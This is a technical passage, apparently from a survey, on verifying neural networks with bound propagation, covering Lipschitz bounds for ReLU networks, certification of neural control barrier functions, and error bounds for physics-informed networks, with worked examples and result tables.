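In deeper networks the main difficulty is the product Jδ, where J is an entry of a later layer's Jacobian and δ is an uncertain slope in [0, 1]. Suppose J lies in [L, U]. If L ≥ 0, the product lies between 0 and J, and if U ≤ 0, it lies between J and 0. These bounds are already linear in J. If J can have either sign, the product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The upper limit is a ReLU of J, and the lower limit is a ReLU turned upside down, so Shi and colleagues use a straight line for each:

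(−L·J + L·U)/(U − L) ≤ Jδ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For J in [−1, 1] these lines are (J − 1)/2 and (J + 1)/2. They are 1 apart everywhere, while the interval [−1, 1] has width 2.

The lines also follow from the McCormick envelope. For these ranges, its two upper planes are Jδ ≤ δ and Jδ ≤ J + 1 − δ. Averaging them cancels δ and gives Jδ ≤ (J + 1)/2. Using only the first plane would leave δ in the bound, and replacing δ by its maximum would give 1, the interval bound.

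Shi and colleagues prove that any other sound line in J is strictly looser than theirs at every point inside [L, U], so there is no slope to search for, unlike in α-CROWN. But as with the McCormick envelope, the proof assumes that J and δ vary independently, so the bound on the whole Jacobian may not be exact.

### RecurJac as a weaker special case

RecurJac, published four years earlier, also works backwards through the chain rule. Where the sign of J is known, it determines the worst-case slope. For example, the upper bound on a positive J times a positive weight uses the largest slope in the range. The algorithm sets the slope to this worst case and multiplies it into the neighbouring weight matrices, which removes one layer from the problem, and then repeats the procedure. Where the sign of J is unknown, the algorithm uses an interval instead, which for a ReLU is L ≤ Jδ ≤ U.

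Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac's recursion is a form of bound propagation. If they replace their two bounding lines with the interval [L, U] whenever J can have either sign, their method computes the same Jacobian bounds as RecurJac, provided both start from the same slope ranges. RecurJac uses the interval even when the slope is certain and no relaxation is needed.

The interval matters more as networks get deeper, because more entries have an unknown sign. Zhang and colleagues tested RecurJac on handwritten-digit classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Against the most likely wrong label, it proved an average safe radius of 0.116 for a three-layer network and 0.074 for a four-layer one, compared with 0.096 and 0.042 for its predecessor, Fast-Lip. On a ten-layer colour-image network, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per constant on one processor core. A version that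 runs from the input forwards gave slightly tighter bounds in some tests but took an hour or more.

### Splitting on slopes

In the two-neuron example, splitting one neuron removes the error. If s1 = 1, the Jacobian is (1 + s2, 1 − s2). Neither entry can be negative, so the norm is their sum, (1 + s2) + (1 − s2) = 2. If s1 = 0, the norm is 2·s2, which is at most 2. Intervals would still give 3 in the first case because they bound the two entries separately.

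Shi and colleagues do the same in larger networks. Their search repeatedly takes the cases with the loosest bounds and splits one uncertain neuron in each, giving it slope 0 in one half and slope 1 in the other. They score each candidate neuron by multiplying (U − L)²/2, the area between the two lines, by the size of the coefficient that reaches the product. Slopes strictly between 0 and 1 need no separate case because the Jacobian is linear in each slope when the others are fixed, so its norm is largest at 0 or 1.

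The search leaves the ranges of the other neurons unchanged, so it can include combinations of slopes that no input produces. Its bound may therefore stay above the true constant even when there is nothing left to split. On a four-layer network, the search stopped after 16 seconds, well before its 60-second limit, with a bound of 12.36. LipMIP gives an exact value of 12.32, and the unchanged ranges probably explain the small gap.

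### What the 2022 experiments found

The first tests used small networks with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per layer, over an input box of radius 0.1. The other methods were the product of layer norms, LipMIP, RecurJac, LipBaB (intervals with branch and bound) and LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming. LipSDP bounds changes in Euclidean length, so its values include a conversion factor of √16 = 4, which puts it at a disadvantage. Each entry gives the bound, with the time in brackets.

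| Method | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 29.25 (0 s) | 36.99 (0 s) | 180.87 (0 s) |
| LipMIP | 15.42 (7 s) | 12.32 (382 s) | 18,938 (stopped at 1,000 s) |
| LipSDP | 25.88 (10 s) | 24.57 (29 s) | 49.00 (1,827 s) |
| LipBaB | 15.42 (6 s) | 13.74 (60 s) | 963.83 (61 s) |
| RecurJac | 15.45 (17 s) | 13.95 (24 s) | 195.16 (42 s) |
| Shi and colleagues, no splitting | 16.00 (2 s) | 13.24 (9 s) | 35.64 (22 s) |
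| Shi and colleagues, with splitting | 15.42 (5 s) | 12.36 (16 s) | 30.32 (60 s) |

The new relaxation's advantage appears in deeper networks. At eight layers, RecurJac's bound is looser than the product of norms, while the new method without splitting is about five times tighter than RecurJac. At two layers, RecurJac is slightly tighter than the new method without splitting. This seems to contradict RecurJac's status as a weaker special case of the new method, but different starting ranges for the neurons could explain it.

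The size of the box matters as much, because local methods lose their advantage once most neurons are uncertain. On a three-layer network with 64 neurons per layer and a radius of 0.01, RecurJac, LipBaB, LipMIP and the new method all found the exact value, 15.49. At a radius of 0.2, the new method gave 40.34 without splitting and 32.70 with it. LipSDP gave a tighter bound of 27.27, even with the conversion factor, and its bound holds for all inputs, not just those in the box.

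On image classifiers, only the product of norms and RecurJac's relaxation could compete on the larger networks. For two of these, Shi and colleagues had to reimplement the relaxation inside their own program because the original RecurJac could not handle the networks. These are averages over 100 test images:

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac's relaxation | Shi and colleagues, no splitting |
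|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 (5 s) |
| Digits, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 (8 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million (30 s) |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 (137 s) |

Splitting lowered the first value from 688 to 397 in under a minute, on a network with only 40 hidden neurons. On the convolutional digit network, which has about 9,000, a minute of splitting lowered the bound by less than 0.3%.

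Nobody knows the true constants of the larger networks, so the table shows which method gives the tighter bound but not how close any bound is to the true constant. The bound for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, is too large to certify much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a constant of 1.05 million means the output could change by up to about 4,100 when every pixel changes by 1/255.

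Some properties depend only on the sign of a derivative. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income, then let one feature vary over its full range while holding the others fixed. They proved that the prediction always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people and with age for 40. RecurJac proved the same for 95 and 32 people, respectively.

### Later work

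The 2022 method is now part of auto_LiRPA, the standard software. The documentation lists it as bound propagation for "higher-order computational graphs", although the derivatives it bounds are first derivatives.

Shi and colleagues warned that their bounds could become much looser for input changes measured in the Euclidean norm, and some later work handles that case with semidefinite programming. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, add a test that can confirm a computed bound is exact. Their semidefinite problems become intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input of interest. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, replace one large semidefinite problem with a sequence of small ones, so that computation grows only linearly with depth. In their experiments,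 as the input region shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre. These results do not replace the figures above, which use a different norm.

Other researchers have applied the derivative graph to smooth networks. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) uses CROWN to bound the Jacobian of a network that certifies a control system's stability. The paper derives bounding lines directly for the derivative of tanh, a smooth, bell-shaped function of the neuron's input, instead of composing lines for tanh, squares and products.

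### Why ReLU networks stop at order one

Once the on or off state of every neuron is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) states that the Jacobian is therefore the same at all points that share an activation pattern. So the second derivative is zero inside each linear piece and does not exist on the boundaries between pieces where the gradient jumps.

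The second derivative of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists, but zero is useless as a bound because it doesn't limit how far the gradient can move. For example, the slope of a single ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, while its second derivative is zero everywhere else. Kinks don't cause this problem for first derivatives, because the network's output is continuous and integrating its slope along a line gives the full change in output. The gradient is not continuous, so integrating the second derivative misses every jump.

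Clarke's construction cannot give a ReLU network a useful second derivative, because it needs a function whose rate of change is bounded, and the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. More computation or a better relaxation would not help either, because the network's second derivative is 0 wherever it exists, whatever function the network approximates. For example, a ReLU network with enough pieces can match x² on [0, 1] as closely as desired in both value and slope, but its second derivative is never the correct value, 2.

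## First derivatives of smooth networks: control barrier functions

The gradient of a smooth network varies continuously with the input, so linear functions of the input can bound it closely. Control engineers need such bounds when they use a network to certify that a machine can always avoid unsafe states.

### What a barrier function certifies

Consider a boat that moves along a line, with rocks at x = −2 and x = 2. A current carries it away from the centre at speed |x|, and its motor can add any velocity u between −1 and 1. Its motion is therefore

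ẋ = x + u,

where the dot means the rate of change over time. Every position between the rocks is safe for the moment, but not all of them are safe for good. At x = 1.5 the current is stronger than the motor, so the boat will hit the rocks whatever it does. It can stay safe forever only if it starts in [−1, 1].

A control barrier function B marks out a set of this kind as the states where B(x) ≥ 0. The set must lie inside the safe set, and at every state in it some permitted control u must satisfy

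∇B(x) · f(x) + ∇B(x) · g(x)u + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

Here f is the motion without control, g describes how the controls act, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Often α(B) is a constant times B. The products ∇B · f and ∇B · g are the Lie derivatives of B along f and g, and the first two terms add up to the rate at which B changes as the system moves. B can decrease inside the set, but only at a limited rate. It can't decrease at the boundary, where B = 0, so the system can't leave the set.

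For the boat, B(x) = 1 − x² works. The best control pushes towards the centre at full power, and with α(B) = B the left-hand side is

−2x² + 2|x| + 1 − x² = (1 − |x|)(1 + 3|x|),

which is never negative on [−1, 1]. The more ambitious choice 4 − x² covers everything between the rocks and fails, since at x = 2 the left-hand side is −8 + 4 + 0 = −4.

For more complicated systems, researchers train a network to serve as B and must then prove that the condition holds for every state in the set. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient bounds with linear bounds on the dynamics for ReLU networks. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues) uses bound propagation and branch and bound inside the training loop. Vertovec and colleagues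 propagate linear bounds through the entire gradient computation of a smooth network.

### Linear bounds on the gradient

Their method first encloses the slope of each activation function between two lines. For tanh, this slope is the bell-shaped curve 1 − tanh²(y). The method takes the line through the two ends of the curve and shifts it up and down until the two copies enclose the curve. On [0, 1] this gives

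1 − 0.58y ≤ 1 − tanh²(y) ≤ 1.09 − 0.58y.

The lines are 0.09 apart, while the best constant bounds, 0.42 and 1, are 0.58 apart. On [−1, 1], the curve has the same height at both ends, so the lines are flat and coincide with the constant bounds.

Multiplying these lines by a layer's weights gives linear bounds on that layer's Jacobian in terms of y, the inputs to its neurons. The method then multiplies the layers' Jacobians together, from the last layer to the first:

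1. It rewrites the bounds on the later layer's Jacobian in terms of the earlier layer's y, using the lines for tanh itself that ordinary bound propagation has already computed.
2. Each entry of the product of the two Jacobians is a sum of terms ab, with one factor from each layer. The method replaces each ab with a weighted average of the two planes of its McCormick envelope.
3. The average is linear in a and b. The method substitutes the linear bounds on a and b, choosing the upper or lower one by the sign of the coefficient.
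4. The result is a pair of linear bounds on the product, which the method combines with the next earlier layer in the same way.

At the first layer, y is a linear function of the network's input x, so the final bounds are linear in x. They are bounds of degree one on an expression of order one, whereas the Lipschitz method of Shi and colleagues gives a single number for the whole box. Vertovec and colleagues follow ∂-CROWN, a method for differential equations, in using McCormick envelopes, but avoid its additional forward pass through the network. They weight both planes equally in all their experiments, and note that one could optimise the weights as α-CROWN optimises its slopes.

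### The combined test

The condition also contains the dynamics, which may be nonlinear. The method replaces f and g with first-order Taylor expansions around the centre c of the region:

f(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)(x − c) + remainder.

A bound on the second derivatives of f limits the remainder, which shrinks with the square of the region's size. These are derivatives of the known dynamics, not of the network, so the verification problem still involves only the network's first derivatives. If the dynamics are also a neural network, ordinary bound propagation can supply the linear bounds instead.

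A second round of McCormick envelopes bounds the products of the gradient and the dynamics. Adding a linear lower bound on α(B) then gives a linear lower bound on the whole condition. If this bound is at least zero throughout a region, the condition holds there.

The boat shows why the bounds should be linear. On the region [0.5, 1], the gradient −2x lies in [−2, −1] and the current x lies in [0.5, 1]. Both lower planes of the McCormick envelope reduce to 1 − 3x. Full power towards the centre contributes 2x, and the line 1.5 − 1.5x lies below B. The sum is

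(1 − 3x) + 2x + (1.5 − 1.5x) = 2.5 − 2.5x,

which is at least zero on the whole region. Intervals give −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 for the same sum. Smaller regions do not rescue the interval method either: on [1 − w, 1] it gives −2 + 2(1 − w) + 0 = −2w, which is negative for every width w. At x = 1 the current and the motor cancel exactly, and intervals lose the connection between them.

Two formulas printed in the paper are unsound in some cases, although both are easy to repair and the accompanying code may already differ. For tanh on an interval that contains zero, the paper uses the tangent at the left end as the lower line. On [−0.5, 2] this tangent reaches 1.50 at the right end, where tanh is 0.96. For the control term, the paper's lower bound uses only the lower bound on ∇B · g. If u lies in [−1, 1] and ∇B · g is 0 at some state but its lower bound there is −1, the formula gives a lower bound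 of 1. The true value is 0, because no control affects B at that state. Both errors shrink on smaller regions, but the method never splits a region that has passed the test.

### Splitting the state space into simplices

Linear bounds are loose on large regions, so the method divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). For each simplex there are three possible results:

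- The test succeeds. Either the condition holds throughout the simplex or B is negative there, which leaves nothing to prove. In the unsafe part of the state space B has to be negative.
- The same bounds with their directions reversed show that the condition fails somewhere, which proves that B is not a valid barrier function.
- Neither test is conclusive. The method then cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and tries again.

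A linear function on a simplex takes its minimum at a corner, so checking the n + 1 corners is enough. Vertovec and colleagues prefer simplices to boxes because the condition couples several coordinates, which makes it hard to choose a good one to cut a box along. Their experiments do not compare the two. The mesh is finest where B or the left-hand side of the condition is close to zero. A graphics processor handles many simplices at once.

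### Results on six systems

Vertovec and colleagues tested tanh networks on six systems and compared their method with dReal, an SMT solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Here the formula is satisfied wherever the barrier condition fails, so the proof is complete if dReal shows that no values satisfy it. The first four systems have two or three dimensions and no control input.

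| System | Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| No control | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| No control | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | ran out of time |
| No control | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | ran out of time |
| Two-dimensional, with control | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
| Cart-pole, with control | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

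The method fully certified all six networks, so the experiments do not show where it fails. It was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two systems that both could handle, though part of this gap comes from the graphics processor (an old one with 6 GB of memory).

The number of dimensions probably limits the method. The cart-pole, a cart that balances a hinged pole, has four dimensions (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed). It needed three million regions, although its network was no larger than those of the first three systems. The test also covers only a box of states and does not check that B is negative at the box's outer edges. The cart-pole's box allows the pole to lean by up to 30°. Unless B is negative at that angle, the pole can lean further, into states that the proof does not cover.

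### Constant bounds on the gradient

A later method, LightCROWN, goes up to six dimensions with simpler gradient bounds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, compute the exact range of each activation's slope over its input interval. For tanh, the largest slope is at zero if the interval contains zero, and the smallest is at the endpoint furthest from zero. They multiply these ranges backwards through the layers with interval arithmetic. This avoids the McCormick weights, but the gradient bounds have degree zero, so they lose the cancellation that the boat example needs.

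They check only the boundary of the set, which they cover with small boxes. This is enough in principle, because a system that moves continuously has to cross the boundary to leave. The table gives the percentage of boxes verified with α = 0 for adversarially trained networks (trained on the worst small changes to the state) with one hidden layer. The baseline is a CROWN-style method that the researchers adapted from Hu and colleagues' code.

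| System | Dimensions | Baseline | LightCROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Dubins car (a simple steering model) | 3 | 75.6% | 90.5% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 37.5% | 92.8% |

The improvement on the quadrotor is large, but a safety proof requires every box to be verified, so none of these networks has a complete certificate. With the stricter setting α = 0.5, the quadrotor's figure falls to 44.7%. The networks are small, with 6, 64 and 8 hidden neurons for the three systems.

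The evidence has two further weaknesses. First, LightCROWN searches for the boundary by evaluating the network at the corners of each box and keeping the box if the signs differ, so it misses a boundary that bulges into a box through one face without reaching a corner. Bounding the network's value over the box would fix this. Second, LightCROWN sometimes verifies fewer boxes than the baseline, such as 47.9% against 50.5% for a car network with ordinary training. If its bounds were always at least as tight, as the paper claims, it would verify every box that the baseline does. The paper attributes the lower figures to how the bounds spread around zero, but this does not resolve the contradiction.

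### Control through acceleration

Suppose the boat's motor controls its acceleration instead of its velocity, there is no current, and the only hazard is a wall at position p = 1. With velocity v, the motion is ṗ = v and v̇ = u. The obvious safety function is the distance to the wall, h = 1 − p. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so no control can satisfy the barrier condition at high speed. The control first appears in the second rate of change, ḧ = −u.

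The number of times one must differentiate h along the motion before the control appears is its relative degree, which is two here. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, note that most mechanical systems and their safety requirements have a relative degree above one. The standard remedy is a high-order control barrier function, which applies the barrier condition repeatedly. For the wall, with positive constants γ1 and γ2, one defines

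ψ1 = ḣ + γ1h = −v + γ1(1 − p)

and requires that some permitted control satisfies

ψ̇1 + γ2ψ1 = −u − (γ1 + γ2)v + γ1γ2(1 − p) ≥ 0.

In general, a function h of relative degree r leads to a condition with r derivatives along the motion. If h is a network, the condition contains the network's partial derivatives up to order r. The method of Vertovec and colleagues covers only r = 1.

The order can also rise when the network describes the dynamics. Pan and colleagues use a fixed formula for the distance to an obstacle and train a network to predict unknown forces such as wind. A condition of relative degree r then contains derivatives of this network up to order r − 1. They compute these by automatic differentiation at the robot's current state, 100 times a second in simulation, so they need no bounds over a region. Their safety guarantee is probabilistic and relies on a bound on the network's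 prediction error. But their condition also contains the derivative of the true force, which they replace with the network's derivative. The bound does not cover this step, because a small error in a function's value does not imply a small error in its slope.

Letting the barrier function depend on velocity often avoids high-order conditions. If the boat can brake with u = −1, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v towards the wall. For v > 0, the function B = 1 − p − v²/2 has rate of change −v − vu, which is zero under full braking, so the condition holds with first derivatives alone. The cart-pole experiment works the same way. The safe set restricts only the cart's position and the force acts on acceleration, but the network takes all four coordinates as input. This is not possible when the safety function is already given as a network of position only, such as a learned map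 of obstacles.

### Random disturbances

For a system with continuous random disturbances, even the basic condition has order two. Suppose a random kick moves the state from x to x + s or x − s with equal probability. To first order the two changes in a function V cancel, but its curvature leaves an average change of about ½s²V″(x). In the standard model of continuous noise, s² is proportional to the length of the time step, so this term is as important as the ordinary motion. With drift f and noise of strength g, the expected rate of change of V in one dimension is

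GV = f·V′ + ½g²·V″,

where G is called the generator of the process.

The second derivative can decide whether a system is stable. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives an example with drift 0.4x and noise of strength x. Without noise the state grows exponentially, but with noise it almost surely tends to zero. The function V = |x|^0.1 shows this away from x = 0. The first-derivative term is 0.04V, so a check that left out the second derivative would find that V grows. The second-derivative term is −0.045V, so V actually decreases on average by 0.005V per unit of time.

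Neustroev and colleagues train a network V to be a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value decreases until the system reaches a target. If V is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 10 at every unsafe state, the system reaches the target without first entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A similar pair of levels inside the target bounds the probability of staying there.

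To verify that V decreases, they use Singla and Feizi's exact formula for the Hessian of a network. The formula has one term per hidden layer, and each term combines the second derivatives of the activations with two copies of a Jacobian. They need only the diagonal of the Hessian because the noise in their examples acts on each coordinate independently. Correlated noise would also require mixed second derivatives.

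They divide the state space into boxes, propagate intervals through the formula, and split any box where the upper bound on GV is not negative. They report that the bounds on GV are much looser than those on V and that they often had to split boxes.

Their two test systems, a pendulum and a model of random growth, are both two-dimensional. The pendulum's certificate network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its verification starts with a grid of 400 × 400 boxes, which can be split up to five times. On a laptop, one verification averaged 15 seconds for the pendulum and 21 seconds for the growth model. With 400 divisions per coordinate, a four-dimensional system such as the cart-pole would start with 25.6 billion boxes.

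In a system that moves in discrete steps, the condition has order zero even with noise. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) handles this case with branch and bound and linear relaxations of the network's output.

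## Second derivatives: certifying neural solutions of differential equations

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates a quantity to its rates of change in time and space. Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid moving along a line, is

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x² = 0,

where u(t, x) is the velocity at time t and position x. The second derivative comes from friction inside the fluid and gives the equation order two. In the usual test problem, t runs from 0 to 1 and x from −1 to 1. The fluid starts with velocity −sin(πx) and stays at rest at both ends.

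### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) approximates the solution of such an equation. Its inputs are t and x, its output is an estimate of u, and automatic differentiation gives the output's derivatives at any chosen point. Putting these into the left-hand side of the equation gives the residual, which is zero everywhere for an exact solution. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

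the average of (residual)² over randomly sampled points + λ · (errors in the initial and boundary conditions)²,

where the constant λ sets how much the conditions count.

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are attractive because, once trained, they can be much faster than classical solvers. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) give the example of the diffusion-sorption equation, which describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater. A classical solver took 60 seconds per point, while a trained PINN took 0.003 seconds.

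A small average residual does not limit the residual at the worst point. Suppose the squared residual is 21 on one hundred-thousandth of the domain and zero elsewhere. The average is then 0.00021, and there is a 90% chance that 10,000 random test points all miss the bad region. The diffusion-sorption network, taken from a public collection of benchmarks, behaves similarly. Its largest squared residual was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points but 21.09 at a million. Even the larger sample gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

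Eiras and colleagues therefore call a PINN correct if its initial-condition error, boundary-condition error, and residual stay within chosen tolerances at every point of the domain. The initial condition has order zero, so ordinary CROWN can check it. Boundary conditions can have order one, for example when the slope must be the same at both ends. The residual has the same order as the equation, and they bound it with their method, ∂-CROWN.

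### Bounds on the value, then the slope, then the curvature

Take a neuron with input y and output z = σ(y), where σ is tanh. Let σ′ and σ″ be the derivatives of σ, and let y′, y″, z′ and z″ be derivatives with respect to one input of the network, say x. In this notation, the earlier chain-rule formulas are

z′ = σ′(y) · y′,

z″ = σ″(y) · (y′)² + σ′(y) · y″.

Since y is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, y′ and y″ are the same weighted sums of that layer's z′ and z″. The two formulas therefore carry the derivatives through the whole network. ∂-CROWN bounds them in four steps:

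1. Ordinary CROWN gives linear bounds on the input y of every neuron and on the output u.
2. For the first derivative, the method encloses σ′(y) between two lines and uses a McCormick envelope for the product σ′(y) · y′.
3. For the second derivative, it encloses σ″(y) between two lines and needs three envelopes: one for σ″(y) · y′, one for multiplying the result by y′ again, and one for σ′(y) · y″. The bounds on σ′(y) and y′ come from step 2.
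4. For the residual, it uses further envelopes for products in the equation itself, such as u · ∂u/∂x, and adds everything up.

All four steps give results that are linear in t and x, so for Burgers' equation ∂-CROWN gives a linear bound on a second-order differential expression.

Steps 2 and 3 work backwards through the layers, and each layer's formula also contains y. ∂-CROWN replaces each y with the linear bounds from step 1, so once those bounds are computed, the work for a derivative grows only in proportion to the depth. Full backward substitution, as in auto_LiRPA, would trace every y back through all the earlier layers, and the work would grow with the square of the depth.

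This shortcut loses some of the cancellation between paths that a full backward pass keeps. When two paths from the same y should cancel, ∂-CROWN uses the upper bound on y for one and the lower bound for the other, so the gap between the bounds stays in the result.

The envelopes lose more precision, because they bound (y′)² as a product of two unrelated quantities. Suppose σ″(y) is exactly 0.5 and y′ lies in [−1, 1], so the term 0.5 · (y′)² is never negative. The first product, 0.5y′, lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and multiplying it by y′ with an envelope gives the two lower planes −y′ − 0.5 and y′ − 0.5. Averaging them equally gives −0.5, and no other weighting gives a better lower bound over the whole interval. In a real layer the loss can be larger, because ∂-CROWN uses a separate envelope for each neuron of the previous layer.

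### Lines for the derivatives of tanh

The lines for σ′ and σ″ need more care than those for tanh because these curves switch between convex and concave more often. The bell-shaped σ′ is convex up to y = −0.66, concave from there to 0.66, and convex beyond. The curve σ″ has four such regions, with boundaries at −1.15, 0 and 1.15.

Eiras and colleagues derive the lines by hand, according to the regions that contain the two ends of the neuron's range. This gives six cases for σ′ and ten for σ″, of three general kinds:

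- If both ends lie in the same region, one line joins the two ends of the curve and the other is a tangent.
- If they lie in neighbouring regions, each line passes through one end of the curve and touches the curve at another point.
- If a whole region lies between them, there can be two good lines on the same side of the curve, one starting from each end. The method takes a weighted average of the two.

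For example, σ″ is convex on [0, 1]. Joining its ends and taking the tangent at the midpoint gives, with outward rounding,

−0.45 − 0.56y ≤ σ″(y) ≤ −0.63y.

These lines are at most 0.45 apart, while the best constant bounds, −0.77 and 0, are 0.77 apart.

### Greedy splitting

One pass over the whole domain gives a very loose bound, so ∂-CROWN splits the domain. It first samples points to estimate the true range of the residual. It then repeatedly takes the piece whose proved bounds lie furthest outside that range, cuts it into four equal pieces and bounds each one. The samples only guide the splitting. The final bound is the worst proved bound over all pieces, so it is sound even if the samples are poor.

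Eiras and colleagues tested the parts of the method by running several variants on Burgers' equation for 10,000 seconds each. They report squared residuals, so this table gives the square roots, which are bounds on the residual itself.

| Variant | Splits | Bound on the residual |
|---|---|---|
| ∂-CROWN | 130,000 | 3.6 |
| Same, with uniform splitting | 160,000 | 12.3 |
| Same, with simpler lines for σ′ and σ″ | not given | 20.8 |
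| auto_LiRPA | 19,000 | 13.3 |
| Interval bound propagation | 5,000,000 | 52.7 |

The simpler lines replace the hand-derived cases with constants wherever the range spans more than one region, which makes the bound almost six times looser. auto_LiRPA may well give tighter bounds on each piece, but it is slower and completes only a seventh as many splits as ∂-CROWN in the same time. Intervals are fast enough for 38 times as many splits as ∂-CROWN but still give the worst bound.

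All of these bounds are loose. Even the best one, after almost three hours, is 27 times the largest residual found in a million samples, which is 0.13.

### Certificates for four equations

Eiras and colleagues allowed two million splits per equation for the main results. All four networks use tanh and have two inputs, t and x. The table again gives square roots of the published figures.

| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Largest residual, 10,000 samples | Largest residual, 1 million samples | Proved bound | Time |
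|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.035 | 0.134 | 0.321 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.0270 | 0.0277 | 0.0745 | 14 days |
| Allen-Cahn | 6 × 40 | 3.277 | 3.280 | 3.292 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.033 | 4.592 | 4.620 | 28 days |

The initial and boundary conditions were much easier. Each took at most 40 minutes, and the proved errors are all about 0.04 or less.

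The proved bounds are tightest for Allen-Cahn and diffusion-sorption, within 1% of the sampled maximum, partly because the networks for these equations are inaccurate. Their residuals have high peaks, and a loose bound elsewhere does no harm as long as it stays below the peak. On Burgers and Schrödinger the residual is small everywhere, so the bounds have to be tight everywhere. For these two, the proved bound on the squared residual came within a factor of ten of the sampled maximum (about three for the residual itself) only after about two million splits.

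The Allen-Cahn equation describes how the components of an alloy separate:

∂u/∂t + 5u(u² − 1) − 0.0001 · ∂²u/∂x² = 0.

For u between −1 and 1, the middle term never exceeds 1.93 in size, so a residual of 3.28 is a serious violation of the equation. Sampling a million points had already revealed this violation, and the certificate adds only that the residual is not much larger anywhere.

The run times were measured on a laptop without using its graphics processor, so parallel hardware would shorten them. The number of splits is a more basic limit. On Burgers' equation, increasing the splits from 130,000 to two million, a factor of 15, reduced the bound's excess over the sampled maximum from 3.5 to 0.19, a factor of 19. This is roughly the expected rate for two inputs, since four times as many pieces have sides half as long, and halving the sides divides the gap of a McCormick envelope by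 four. With three space dimensions and time, dividing the gap by four would take 16 times as many pieces.

Different training can also lower the proved bound. Eiras and colleagues trained a second Burgers network on points that a short search had moved towards larger residuals. Its largest sampled residual was 0.06 and its proved bound was 0.155, less than half the first network's bound. They report 125,000 splits for this network and two million for the first, but the same run time for both, so either the 125,000 or the run time listed with it is probably a misprint. They could not get the same training to work reliably for Schrödinger's equation.

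### What a third derivative would require

Some equations contain third derivatives, such as the Korteweg–de Vries equation for waves in shallow water. Differentiating the formula for z″ once more gives

z‴ = σ‴(y) · (y′)³ + 3σ″(y) · y′ · y″ + σ′(y) · y‴.

Much of ∂-CROWN carries over. The bounds on y, y′ and y″ and the lines for σ′ and σ″ are already available, and the splitting does not depend on the order. The last term also has the same form as before, σ′(y) times the highest derivative, so the backward pass through the layers keeps its shape. Three things are new:

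- Lines for σ‴, which is −2 + 8 tanh²(y) − 6 tanh⁴(y). This curve has five regions, with boundaries at ±0.42 and ±1.57, and therefore 15 cases. A network with a different activation function needs its own set of lines for every derivative up to the third.
- Envelopes for the new products. The first term needs three, one inside another, the second needs two and the third needs one. That makes six, compared with three for the second derivative and one for the first.
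- Formulas for the coefficients of the final linear bounds. They depend on the signs of the weights and of the envelope's coefficients at every layer, and for the second derivative they already fill several pages.

Eiras and colleagues consider this extension relatively straightforward in theory but did not carry it out. They expect looser bounds because the computation is longer and each layer adds error. The cube (y′)³ would have the same problem as the square, since the envelopes do not use the fact that its three factors are equal.

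Some of the manual work looks avoidable. Software can apply the chain rule automatically, and the shifting method that Kern and colleagues use for tanh would also give sound linear bounds for σ‴ if one can find or enclose the points where the slope of σ‴ equals a given value. Later methods bound fourth-order residuals, but only with constants.

### Replacing derivatives with finite differences

Ellinas, Nellikath and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks Approximating Differential Equations*, avoid derivative formulas altogether. They replace ∂u/∂x with the finite difference

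(u(t, x + h) − u(t, x)) / h

for a small step h, and second derivatives with a similar formula. The residual then contains only outputs of the network at neighbouring points, so it has order zero and any ordinary verifier can handle it. They used h = 0.000001 for first derivatives and h = 0.001 for second derivatives.

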